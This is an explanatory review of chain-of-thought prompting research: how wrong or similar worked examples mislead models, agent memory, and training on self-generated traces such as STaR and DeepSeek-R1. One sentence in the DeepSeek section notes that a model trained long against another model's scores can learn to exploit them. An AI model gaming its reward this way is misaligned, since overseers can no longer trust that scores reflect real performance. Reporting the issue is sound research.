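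In one of these, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes at 9 minutes each and has already cooked 8. The rest will take 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The most similar questions were about the same chef with different numbers. In one, he has cooked 7 of 9 potatoes at 3 minutes each, and the generated trace gives 21 minutes, the time for the seven already cooked, instead of 6. In another, he has cooked 5 of 13 at 6 minutes each, and the trace correctly computes 48 minutes for the remaining eight but then adds the 30 minutes already spent, giving 78. After these examples, the model computed 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 and answered 135, the time for all 15 potatoes.

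With random examples, the model answered 63. That prompt also contained a mistake. In a problem about a restaurant bill, seven adults owed $35, and the trace added the number of children, 8, to get $43. Nothing in the potato question would lead to that mistake, and the model didn't repeat it.

The model had already failed all 128 questions without examples, so this experiment cannot distinguish copying a mistake from an example from repeating its own. It does show that unrelated examples, some of them wrong, fixed many mistakes that similar examples did not.

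### How mistakes gather in one group

Similar questions are riskier because the model's mistakes are spread unevenly over the dataset. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 questions into eight groups by similarity, as Auto-CoT does. In one group, the model had answered 52.3% of the questions wrong. They also found error-prone groups in other datasets and when they changed the number of groups.

A little arithmetic shows what this can do to a prompt. If each of eight examples has an independent chance p of being wrong, the prompt contains 8p wrong examples on average, and the chance that all eight are right is

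$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-p)^8$$

For questions drawn at random from the whole set, the chance p that an example is wrong is 0.213. A prompt with eight examples then has 1.7 wrong ones on average and a 15% chance of having none. For questions drawn from the bad group, p is 0.523, so the average rises to 4.2 wrong examples and the chance of having none falls to 0.3%.

Auto-CoT takes one question from each group instead. If all the wrong examples fall into the same group, as Zhang and colleagues suppose, the seven examples from the other groups are certainly right, so at least 87.5% of the eight examples are right. They confuse this share with the chance that all eight are right, which they put at better than 87.5%. That chance depends on the example from the bad group, and a random draw from that group is right about 48% of the time.

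The assumption is also generous. For the bad group to account for all 128 mistakes at a 52.3% error rate, it would need to hold about 245 of the 600 questions. If the eight groups were instead the same size, drawing one random example from each would give 1.7 wrong examples on average, the same as drawing eight from the whole set. The chance that all eight examples drawn from the groups were right would be at most 13%. Grouping may therefore do little to reduce the number of wrong examples, but it limits the prompt to one example from the bad group, so the prompt cannot repeat that group's typical mistake eight times.

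The reduction comes mostly from Auto-CoT's acceptance rules, which favour short questions and short traces. Across all ten datasets, prompts contained about 27 wrong traces among 69 examples without the rules and about 11 with them. The average number of wrong traces fell from 1.3 in 8 to 0.3 on MultiArith, from 3.3 in 8 to 0.7 on SVAMP, and from 3 in 4 to none on the last-letters task. The rules barely helped on commonsense questions, where CSQA went from 3.3 in 7 to 2.7. Those questions are already short, and a short trace for one is no more likely to be right than a long one.

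The GSM8K prompt that Zhang and colleagues published still has wrong answers in two of its eight examples. One is the earlier problem about Sloane's customers. In the other, a friend gives Laurel 24 baby outfits, she receives twice as many at a party, and her mother adds 15 more. The trace adds the 48 from the party and the 15 from her mother to get 63, but leaves out the first 24. The right answer is 87. A third example ends with the right answer but contains a wrong step. It gives Mia's age as 16, which is the difference between her age and Emma's, then gives her correct age of 40 two sentences later.

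The four examples for AQuA are worse. In one, the trace concludes that John had 100 rupees, which isn't among the options, and picks 26, when the right answer is 60. In another, the trace calculates that a car must gain 300 km/h and then picks the option for 120. Yet the model did slightly better with these prompts than with hand-written examples on both datasets. It could evidently perform well despite a fair number of mistakes in its examples, at least of some kinds.

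### Which parts of an example matter

Zhang and colleagues tested this by shuffling either the questions, the traces or the answers among the hand-written examples for MultiArith, so that each shuffled item ended up in the wrong example.

| Part shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Questions | 73.8% |
| Traces | 43.8% |
| Answers | 17.0% |

Shuffling the questions reduced accuracy the least, because each trace still led to the answer that followed it. Shuffling the answers left each trace matched to its question but ending in a number from another problem. Accuracy then fell to about what Kojima and colleagues had measured for prompts with no examples or trace. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the link between trace and answer is critical.

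A generated example can also give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In one, Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies and takes 24 pastries home. The trace restates the problem twice, sets up an equation for the number sold, never solves it, and answers 29 instead of 9. With this example in the prompt, the model handled a potato problem the same way, restating it twice, noting that 8 potatoes and 7 potatoes make 15, and answering 72 minutes.

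Ordinary wrong answers did much less harm in prompts with varied examples. Zhang and colleagues built MultiArith prompts with increasing numbers of wrong examples, using either Auto-CoT's varied examples or examples drawn only from the test question's own group. Wrong examples hurt accuracy more in the same-group prompts, and Auto-CoT's accuracy did not drop significantly even when half its examples were wrong. This result comes from one capable model on one fairly easy dataset, though, and Wan and colleagues blamed wrong examples for Auto-CoT's failure on the same dataset with a smaller model.

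### Invalid steps that cost little

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, went further and made the reasoning invalid in all eight of the usual arithmetic examples. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid trace adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version notes that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number with no basis in the problem, to reach the same correct answer of 39.

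They also damaged the examples in other ways. The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions for three models. Flan-PaLM is Google's PaLM with further training on instructions, including arithmetic problems with traces.

| Examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps, right answers | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
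| Random numbers in place of the question's | 27.5% | 47.2% | 64.6% |
| Steps in a scrambled order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Words and numbers unrelated to the question | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |
| Answers without traces | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe the score with invalid steps as over 80% of the score with valid ones. With invalid steps, text-davinci-002 kept 73% of the improvement that valid steps gave over answers without traces. That loss is real, but small for a prompt in which none of the reasoning works. The model did not imitate the invalid reasoning, and its own trace was sound in almost every case where it reached the right answer. Of the 196 questions it answered correctly with only one of the two prompts, it answered 62 correctly with the invalid prompt.

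Unrelated traces did much more harm. In that version, the chocolate problem is paired with a trace about Patricia's hair that ends in 21. With such examples, text-davinci-002 scored lower than it did with no traces. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its outputs and found that in 15 the reasoning was unrelated to the question, with repeated mentions of cats and dogs. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result for shuffled traces, which also belong to the wrong question.

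Critics objected that such findings rested on a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore tested the idea on all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with three examples per prompt. One invalid example contains the false step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018, but still ends with the right answer. On average, the invalid prompts worked almost as well as the valid ones and better than prompts without traces, although the order varied by task. Schaeffer and colleagues could test only one model, Codex.

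While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published hand-written examples for at least three of the 23 tasks already contained such mistakes, made by accident. In one, the trace replaced −41 with −61 for no reason and then gave −61 × −3 as 123. The product is 183, but 123 was the right answer to the question. The people who wrote the examples confirmed all three errors, so hand-written traces are an imperfect standard for judging generated ones.

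### Why both results can hold

The invalid examples all had right answers, and their steps followed no common rule. The stray 6 in Leah's problem, for example, gives a model nothing to apply to the next question. The potato examples were much more dangerous because they were consistent. Each calculated the total time when the question asked for the remaining time, which is an easy rule to continue. A varied prompt with four wrong examples also has four right ones, and the mistakes mostly have nothing in common.

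The effect also depends on how well the model can do the task without help. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on arithmetic with reasoning traces, lost no accuracy under any kind of damage to the examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH mostly changed little when half of the tokens in the examples were replaced with "XXX" or all the words were shuffled. A model that ignores the examples cannot pick up errors from them. But the 128 MultiArith questions were the ones that text-davinci-002 could not do alone, so it had to rely on a prompt written by the same model, with the same weakness.

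Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested models on tasks where a model can only guess without examples. In one task, the model has to work out from solved examples which arithmetic operation a question calls for. In another, it learns invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". They then changed one example to follow a different rule and left the rest correct. Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task. It fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct.

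Most of the new mistakes followed the wrong example. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, it used the operation from the altered example 81% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 71% of the time. The damage also depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt. These examples had no traces, and the models are small, so the numbers don't carry over directly to worked solutions. The result still suggests a risk in using generated examples to teach a model something new, since the model hasn't already learned anything that would correct a bad example.

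The effect of wrong examples also depends on how many the prompt contains. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of faulty example for GSM8K. Some had the right steps but ended in a random number, while others had the right answer but swapped plus with minus and times with divide throughout the trace. Neither kind made much difference with four or five examples, but each cut accuracy by about half with 40, and the same happened on a set of questions about dates. On coin-flip questions, which have yes-or-no answers, reversed answers did the most damage because the models learned to reverse their own.

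A few random answers did surprisingly little harm here, given that shuffled answers had reduced text-davinci-002 to 17.0%. Yang and colleagues used newer models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5), which probably needed the examples less, but nobody has run the two tests side by side.

The result with swapped signs matters for the prompts that Agarwal and colleagues introduced, which contain hundreds of generated traces. An answer check would accept all 40 traces with swapped signs. The drop by half is close to a worst case, because real traces that pass a check won't all share one flaw, as these did. But a long prompt gives a recurring flaw more chances to appear and makes the model rely more on the prompt.

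### Newer models and stored work

Misleading by similarity is strongest when the new question is identical to the earlier one, as when somebody asks a chatbot to try again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked the question again. Performance fell by 38% on geometry problems and 40% on programming problems.

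Even random wrong answers were enough to lower performance. If a model always solved a geometry problem, Nam and colleagues used a random whole number up to 100 as the wrong answer, and in multiple-choice tests on small open models they used a random wrong option. When they raised the number of repeated mistakes from one to five, the small models' performance fell by a further 14% or more. Starting a fresh conversation is therefore a sensible remedy, since it removes the earlier attempts from the text.

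Even a correct example can mislead a model if it looks too much like the question. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models high-quality traces for closely related problems, and accuracy fell. One problem forbids choosing a chair if both its neighbours are also chosen. After seeing a correct example about forbidden pairs of neighbours, the model ruled out any two adjacent chairs, which is a stricter condition.

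Irrelevant detail in examples can also do harm, though less to strong models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested models on hard logic problems, using eight examples with added distractions and reordered premises but correct traces and answers. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters lost 9.3%, and the 72-billion version lost 4.9%. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their normal scores.

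Like the method Zhang and colleagues rejected, many agents now store their own past work, look up the most similar records and use them as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and compared several rules for what to store. One agent answers questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output followed the stored output, including its mistakes.

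| What the agent adds to its records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed starting set) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every result did worse than keeping the set of examples fixed, because each mistake could become an example for the next task and produce another mistake to store. Checking results against known answers before storing them more than doubled accuracy on hospital records. Approval by a language model was a weaker filter, and for driving it did worse than the fixed set. Checking against known answers worked best, but it needs a correct answer for every task, which an agent in real use seldom has. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people could judge the results instead,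 but that brings back some of the labour that generated examples were meant to save.

Deleting a bad record may not undo its effects, because some agents also store general lessons that they draw from their attempts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a mistaken lesson shapes later attempts, and an agent that reviews those attempts may draw the same lesson again, even after somebody has deleted the original. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

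Their remedy is to keep the records of attempts and their outcomes, but write new lessons for each task and discard them afterwards. With Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, this succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% when keeping only the records, 33.3% when keeping both records and lessons, and 29.3% with no memory. Part of the gain may come from another feature of their system, which uses past results to choose what kind of advice to write. The advantage was also smaller with Gemma-4-31B, a stronger model, which succeeded on 97.3% of the household tasks with temporary lessons and 96.0% with records alone. On simulated science experiments, Gemma did slightly better when it kept both records and lessons.

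## Whether examples still help models trained to reason

In 2022, worked examples had to show a model that it should reason at all. Many newer models have trained on large numbers of reasoning traces and write their own without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and show no working "under any circumstances". A third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens. When the instruction was milder, an AI judge found reasoning steps in 63% of the long replies to GSM8K questions.

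Reasoning still improves accuracy, even where asking for it seems to add little. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition maths with its reasoning mode off. A prompt to reason step by step raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over a request for the answer alone, but the model had written long replies to 79% of the answer-only requests. When the researchers started the answer for it and stopped it after 16 tokens, the gain was 16.0 points. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers. A worked example can help such models only if it does more than remind them to reason.

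### Three models on grade-school maths

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts on GSM8K using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model that scores well on reasoning tests, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training in reasoning.

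The human-written examples came from the GSM8K training set. For the self-generated ones, each model answered all of the roughly 7,500 training questions, and the researchers kept the solutions with correct final answers. They put 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples in each prompt and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the best score for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
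|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Self-generated examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |

Self-generated examples scored 4 to 11 points higher than human-written ones in all three models. Compared with "Let's think step by step" alone, they scored 0.6 points lower with Mathstral, 0.7 higher with Qwen and 3.0 higher with Llama. This comparison favors the examples, because their scores are the best of several settings and the one-sentence prompt had only one. Llama reached 84.4% only with 16 examples. With 1 to 8 examples, it scored between 81.1% and 82.0%, about the same as with none. Someone also had to supply thousands of correct answers to check the self-generated examples, which the one-sentence prompt does not require.

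These self-generated scores come from traces that the models wrote after the prompt "Let's think step by step". Without that prompt, Llama's own examples raised its score to 77.7% at best, less than the human-written ones did. Llama sometimes answers before reasoning when it isn't given the prompt. On a question about mixing two drinks, it first answered 16 litres, then calculated the correct 15, and then reasoned its way back to 16.

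Pushkin and colleagues also tried cleaning the self-generated examples with a program that cut off any text after the solution and removed traces that seemed to skip steps, even if their answers were right. This changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, except with the traces that Llama had written without the extra sentence, where it added 0.7 to 2.2 points. Skipped steps therefore seem to have done little harm in these prompts, although such a simple check may have missed many of them.

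### Better answers or better formatting

Some of the apparent benefit of examples comes from how a scoring program extracts the answers. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and a number, and one of the scoring methods that Pushkin and colleagues used looked for that format. Under this method, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one human-written example, because 96.5% of its replies had no valid answer in that format, and 81.1% with 16 examples. When the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with 16.

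Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in OpenCompass, an open-source testing program. It took the last number in a reply as the answer, even though the prompt had told the model to put its answer in a box. After they corrected this, prompts without examples did best on GSM8K. Examples with solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than ordinary examples but seldom better than none. One exception was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, which did better on MATH with six examples from Qwen2.5-Max. Some older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained a good deal from ordinary examples after the correction, so the results from 2022 were probably right about the models of the time.

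Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their own counts for Llama 3.1 8B suggest otherwise. The model missed 183 GSM8K questions without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors, so the total barely changed.

These counts also show how large a difference has to be before it means much. If a model solves b questions only with examples and c questions only without them, out of n in total, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

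$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

when b and c are similar. Here that is √183 / 1,319, or 1.0 percentage point, so a gap of less than about two points in a single run could easily be chance. The gap in *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, is well above that. Its twelve open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight worked examples and 80.9% with only a request for step-by-step reasoning.

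### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. An example shows the model that it should reason in steps, but it also distracts the model, which has to adopt somebody else's style, follow a format and keep the example's content apart from the new question. As models learn to reason in training, they need this guidance less but are still distracted. Examples in the model's own style should distract it less, which fits the scores for self-generated examples. That advantage may not last, since *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that it shrinks in stronger models, at least in long prompts.

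Ariel and colleagues found that examples can distract models from reasoning. They showed models five questions with bare answers before each GSM8K question and asked for only the final answer. The share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When the models had to answer within 16 tokens, the same kind of examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. So the examples slightly improved short answers, but they also led the models to copy the short format and stop reasoning.

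An unfamiliar style can't be the only reason examples hurt reasoning models. Wang and colleagues gave five of these models DeepSeek-R1's traces for similar problems, and accuracy fell in all five, including two that had trained on R1's traces. On the 2025 AIME, the drop was roughly 6 to 16% with one example and up to 35% with three. The models copied steps that did not fit the new problem.

Wang and colleagues then had the model compare the two problems, write down which methods carried over, and solve the new problem without seeing the example. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on the AIME with this procedure, up from 34.0% when it answered directly. The traces evidently contained something useful, even though placing them before the question hurt performance.

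Other experiments have tried to separate the content of examples from their length. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B classified texts with 58.3% accuracy without examples and 55.9% with them. When the researchers kept the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's final token from drawing on them, accuracy rose to 59.3%. This suggests that the content of the examples caused the drop, although the researchers ran this test on only one compressed model. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that the first example caused 86 to 100% of the total loss in three small models, which also makes length an unlikely cause. But in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), using fewer long examples recovered some of the lost accuracy, so length may matter too.

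"Distraction" therefore seems to cover several different problems, and the trade-off doesn't predict which tasks or models will have them. Pushkin and colleagues tested the trade-off only on one fairly easy set of questions, with small models and random examples, and better-chosen examples might help more.

### Writing an example or reading one

A model can also write its examples in the same reply as its answer, as in analogical prompting. In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared this with putting self-generated examples in a fresh prompt. They told the models not to reason step by step on the test question. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% with no example, 49.1% with one in a fresh prompt and 57.9% when it wrote one before its answer in the same reply. GPT-4o still scored lower when the same example text was reused in a fresh prompt, so the quality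 of the examples does not explain the difference.

Gwak and colleagues attribute the gain to the process of creating a problem. Part of it may come from writing something before the answer, since 50 random letters raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by about a point. The gain was small once the models could reason step by step. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with no example, 72.9% with an example in a fresh prompt and 76.6% when it wrote an example first. Gemini 1.5 Flash's three scores were within a point of each other.

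### Stronger models and unfamiliar tasks

There is less evidence on the strongest models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could predict which of two research ideas would do better. At the lowest of three reasoning settings, it scored 57.7% without examples and 57.9% with three. At the highest, it scored 61.1% without examples and 60.4% with them. More reasoning added about three points, while the examples never changed the score by more than 0.7 points. Every question used the same three examples, so better-chosen ones might still help.

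Examples can help more when the task depends on rules that are new to the model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a task from earlier work by Lepori and colleagues. Each cell of a grid holds a fruit, but the prompt does not show the grid. It lists the fruits along a random walk through the grid, then gives a few pairs in which the second fruit lies two steps to the right of the first. The model must then find the fruit two steps to the right of a new one. Each example is a complete puzzle with the fruits in different places, so the model cannot look up the answer in the examples.

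Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did better with examples on all five grids, and the gains levelled off as the number of examples approached 32. Examples from grids of a different shape also helped. Matsutani and colleagues could read the layout of the grid from the models' internal activations equally well with and without examples, so the examples seem to have helped the models use a layout they had already worked out. Some of the gain may come from shortcuts, such as ruling out certain fruits.

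Accuracy also rose with examples on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with hidden rules, and when models chose actions on websites or legal moves in the board game Othello. For ARC-AGI, the researchers counted correct cells because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle. In the fruit task, they took the model's most probable answer without letting it write a reasoning trace, so a model that reasons at length might need the examples less.

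All these examples had correct answers. Tests by Jiao and colleagues showed that wrong examples easily mislead a model on an unfamiliar task. Self-generated examples are therefore least reliable on the tasks where examples help most, unless somebody can check them.

An example can also help a model follow a required format, though some models no longer need one for this. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), one example raised the share of replies in the right format from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that handles audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 98.7% without an example. Task performance mostly stayed the same.

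### Deciding whether to supply examples

A sensible default is to start without examples and read the failures before adding any. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI recommends this order for its o-series models and adds that any examples should match the instructions closely.

If the reasoning is sound but the layout or tone is wrong, a more precise description of the format is the first thing to try, followed by one example. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* advises adding more examples only if one isn't enough. If the model makes mistakes on a familiar kind of problem, longer reasoning is worth trying before examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by a person, though worked examples still shape how Claude models think about similar problems.

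Examples are worth the effort when the task has unfamiliar rules or conventions, or when the model is too small or old to reason well without help. They should be varied and have checked answers. If the model can already solve some of the questions, it can write the traces itself, preferably after being asked to think step by step.

Running the same test questions with and without the examples can show whether they help, whatever the reason for adding them. A small test will only detect a large effect. If examples change as many outcomes as they did for Llama 3.1, the standard error on 100 questions is 3.7 points, and an apparent gain of five points could easily be chance.

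## Training a model on its own traces

Many models that reason without worked examples learned to do so in training, from traces that a model wrote. The basic method is a loop:

1. The model answers a large set of questions and writes a trace for each.
2. An answer check removes the traces with wrong answers.
3. The model trains on the questions and traces that remain.
4. The improved model answers the questions again, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

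Researchers call the first two steps rejection sampling, especially when the model makes several attempts at each question.

### STaR and its fix for unsolved problems

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples and the 9,741 training questions of CSQA, the multiple-choice commonsense set. In each round they restarted from the original GPT-J and trained it on the newest traces, because training one copy repeatedly could make it overfit, or memorise its examples.

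A question that the model keeps getting wrong never contributes a trace, so the model stops improving once it can solve no new questions. Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked for a trace that led there. One of their prompts includes a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. They removed these hints before training, so the trace looked as if the model had produced it without help. This step, which they called rationalization, is a form of answer-shown generation.

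| GPT-J | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with bare answers | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on bare answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR, answer-blind traces only | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR, with answer-shown traces added | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CSQA, this brought GPT-J almost level with GPT-3, a model about 30 times as large, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. By the end, GPT-J was training on traces it had written without seeing the answer for 78.2% of the questions, and on traces it had written after being shown the answer for another 8.5%. This came to about 8,400 traces, built up from ten written by people.

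GSM8K offers little evidence about the fix. Traces generated with the answer shown covered only 0.5% of the training questions there, or about 37 problems, and the version with the fix also ran for ten more rounds. Its lead of 0.6 points was eight test problems. The fix mattered more for adding two whole numbers. One round with it raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, whereas without it the model generally had to master sums of one length before it improved on the next. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 answers without reasoning.

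The loop works best when answers are hard to guess. CSQA offers five options, so a random guess passes the answer check a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found right answers supported by poor arguments. When they sampled with more randomness to collect extra traces, more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The starting model also has to solve some questions by itself. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often improves accuracy but makes calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, much worse.

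Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rank traces for CSQA questions, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's traces to those that people had written for an earlier dataset. Zelikman and colleagues thought this showed how hard it is to get good explanations from people in bulk, and did not conclude that GPT-J explained things as well as a person.

### DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To raise the expected number of right answers, J, training should move the model's parameters in the direction

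$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its known answer, while r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ are the model's trace and answer. The first factor is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so it serves as the answer check. Only traces with right answers affect the model, and each of these becomes more probable as a whole, including any flawed steps.

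The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this idea on a much larger scale. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero from a base model, which had learned only to continue text, without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. A program checked the model's final answers, comparing mathematical answers with known results and running tests on code. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping to a simple format, but did not assess the steps in between.

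A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely, so R1-Zero also learned from its wrong traces, which STaR discarded. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

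R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 traces per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million traces in total. It went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when only the most common of its 16 answers to each problem was graded.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the more usable R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning, a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the second fine-tuning round used about 800,000 samples, some of which involved no reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder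 than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of reasoning traces as 600,000.

The readable starting examples did not make the model better at mathematics. An early version trained on them scored only 59.0% on AIME, and Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero.

People still had to supply the questions, answers and code tests, and collect the starting examples. For tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can score an answer, DeepSeek used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because a model that trains for long against another model's scores can learn to exploit them. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation.

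Even R1-Zero's traces depend partly on text written by others. The base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code from the web, including many worked solutions, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

### Writing towards a known answer

R1-Zero wrote its traces without being shown the answers. Other training recipes still use STaR's fix and show the model the answer when it fails. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on traces written this way affects a model.

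Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, write traces for a set of mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem. The other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. For 935 problems, there was a trace of each kind that passed an answer check. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the 935 traces written without the answer and another on the 935 written with it, using the same settings, and repeated this three times. They did the same for programming problems, with a separate set of traces.

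| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (500 MATH problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and maths) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on the answer-blind traces left that score unchanged, while training on the answer-shown traces lowered it by 16 points. The drop grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels to about 20 points on the two hardest. On AIME, the drop was 27 points, or about 16 of the 60 problems. On the multiple-choice tests, the differences were small enough to be chance.

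Length does not explain the loss. The answer-shown traces were usually shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown partner, keeping the correct answer at the end. Another copy of the model, trained on these shortened traces, scored 95.0%.

The copy trained on answer-shown traces ran on without producing an answer on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind copy. On the problems both copies finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer solutions, about 17,900 characters against 13,900, although the traces it trained on were shorter.

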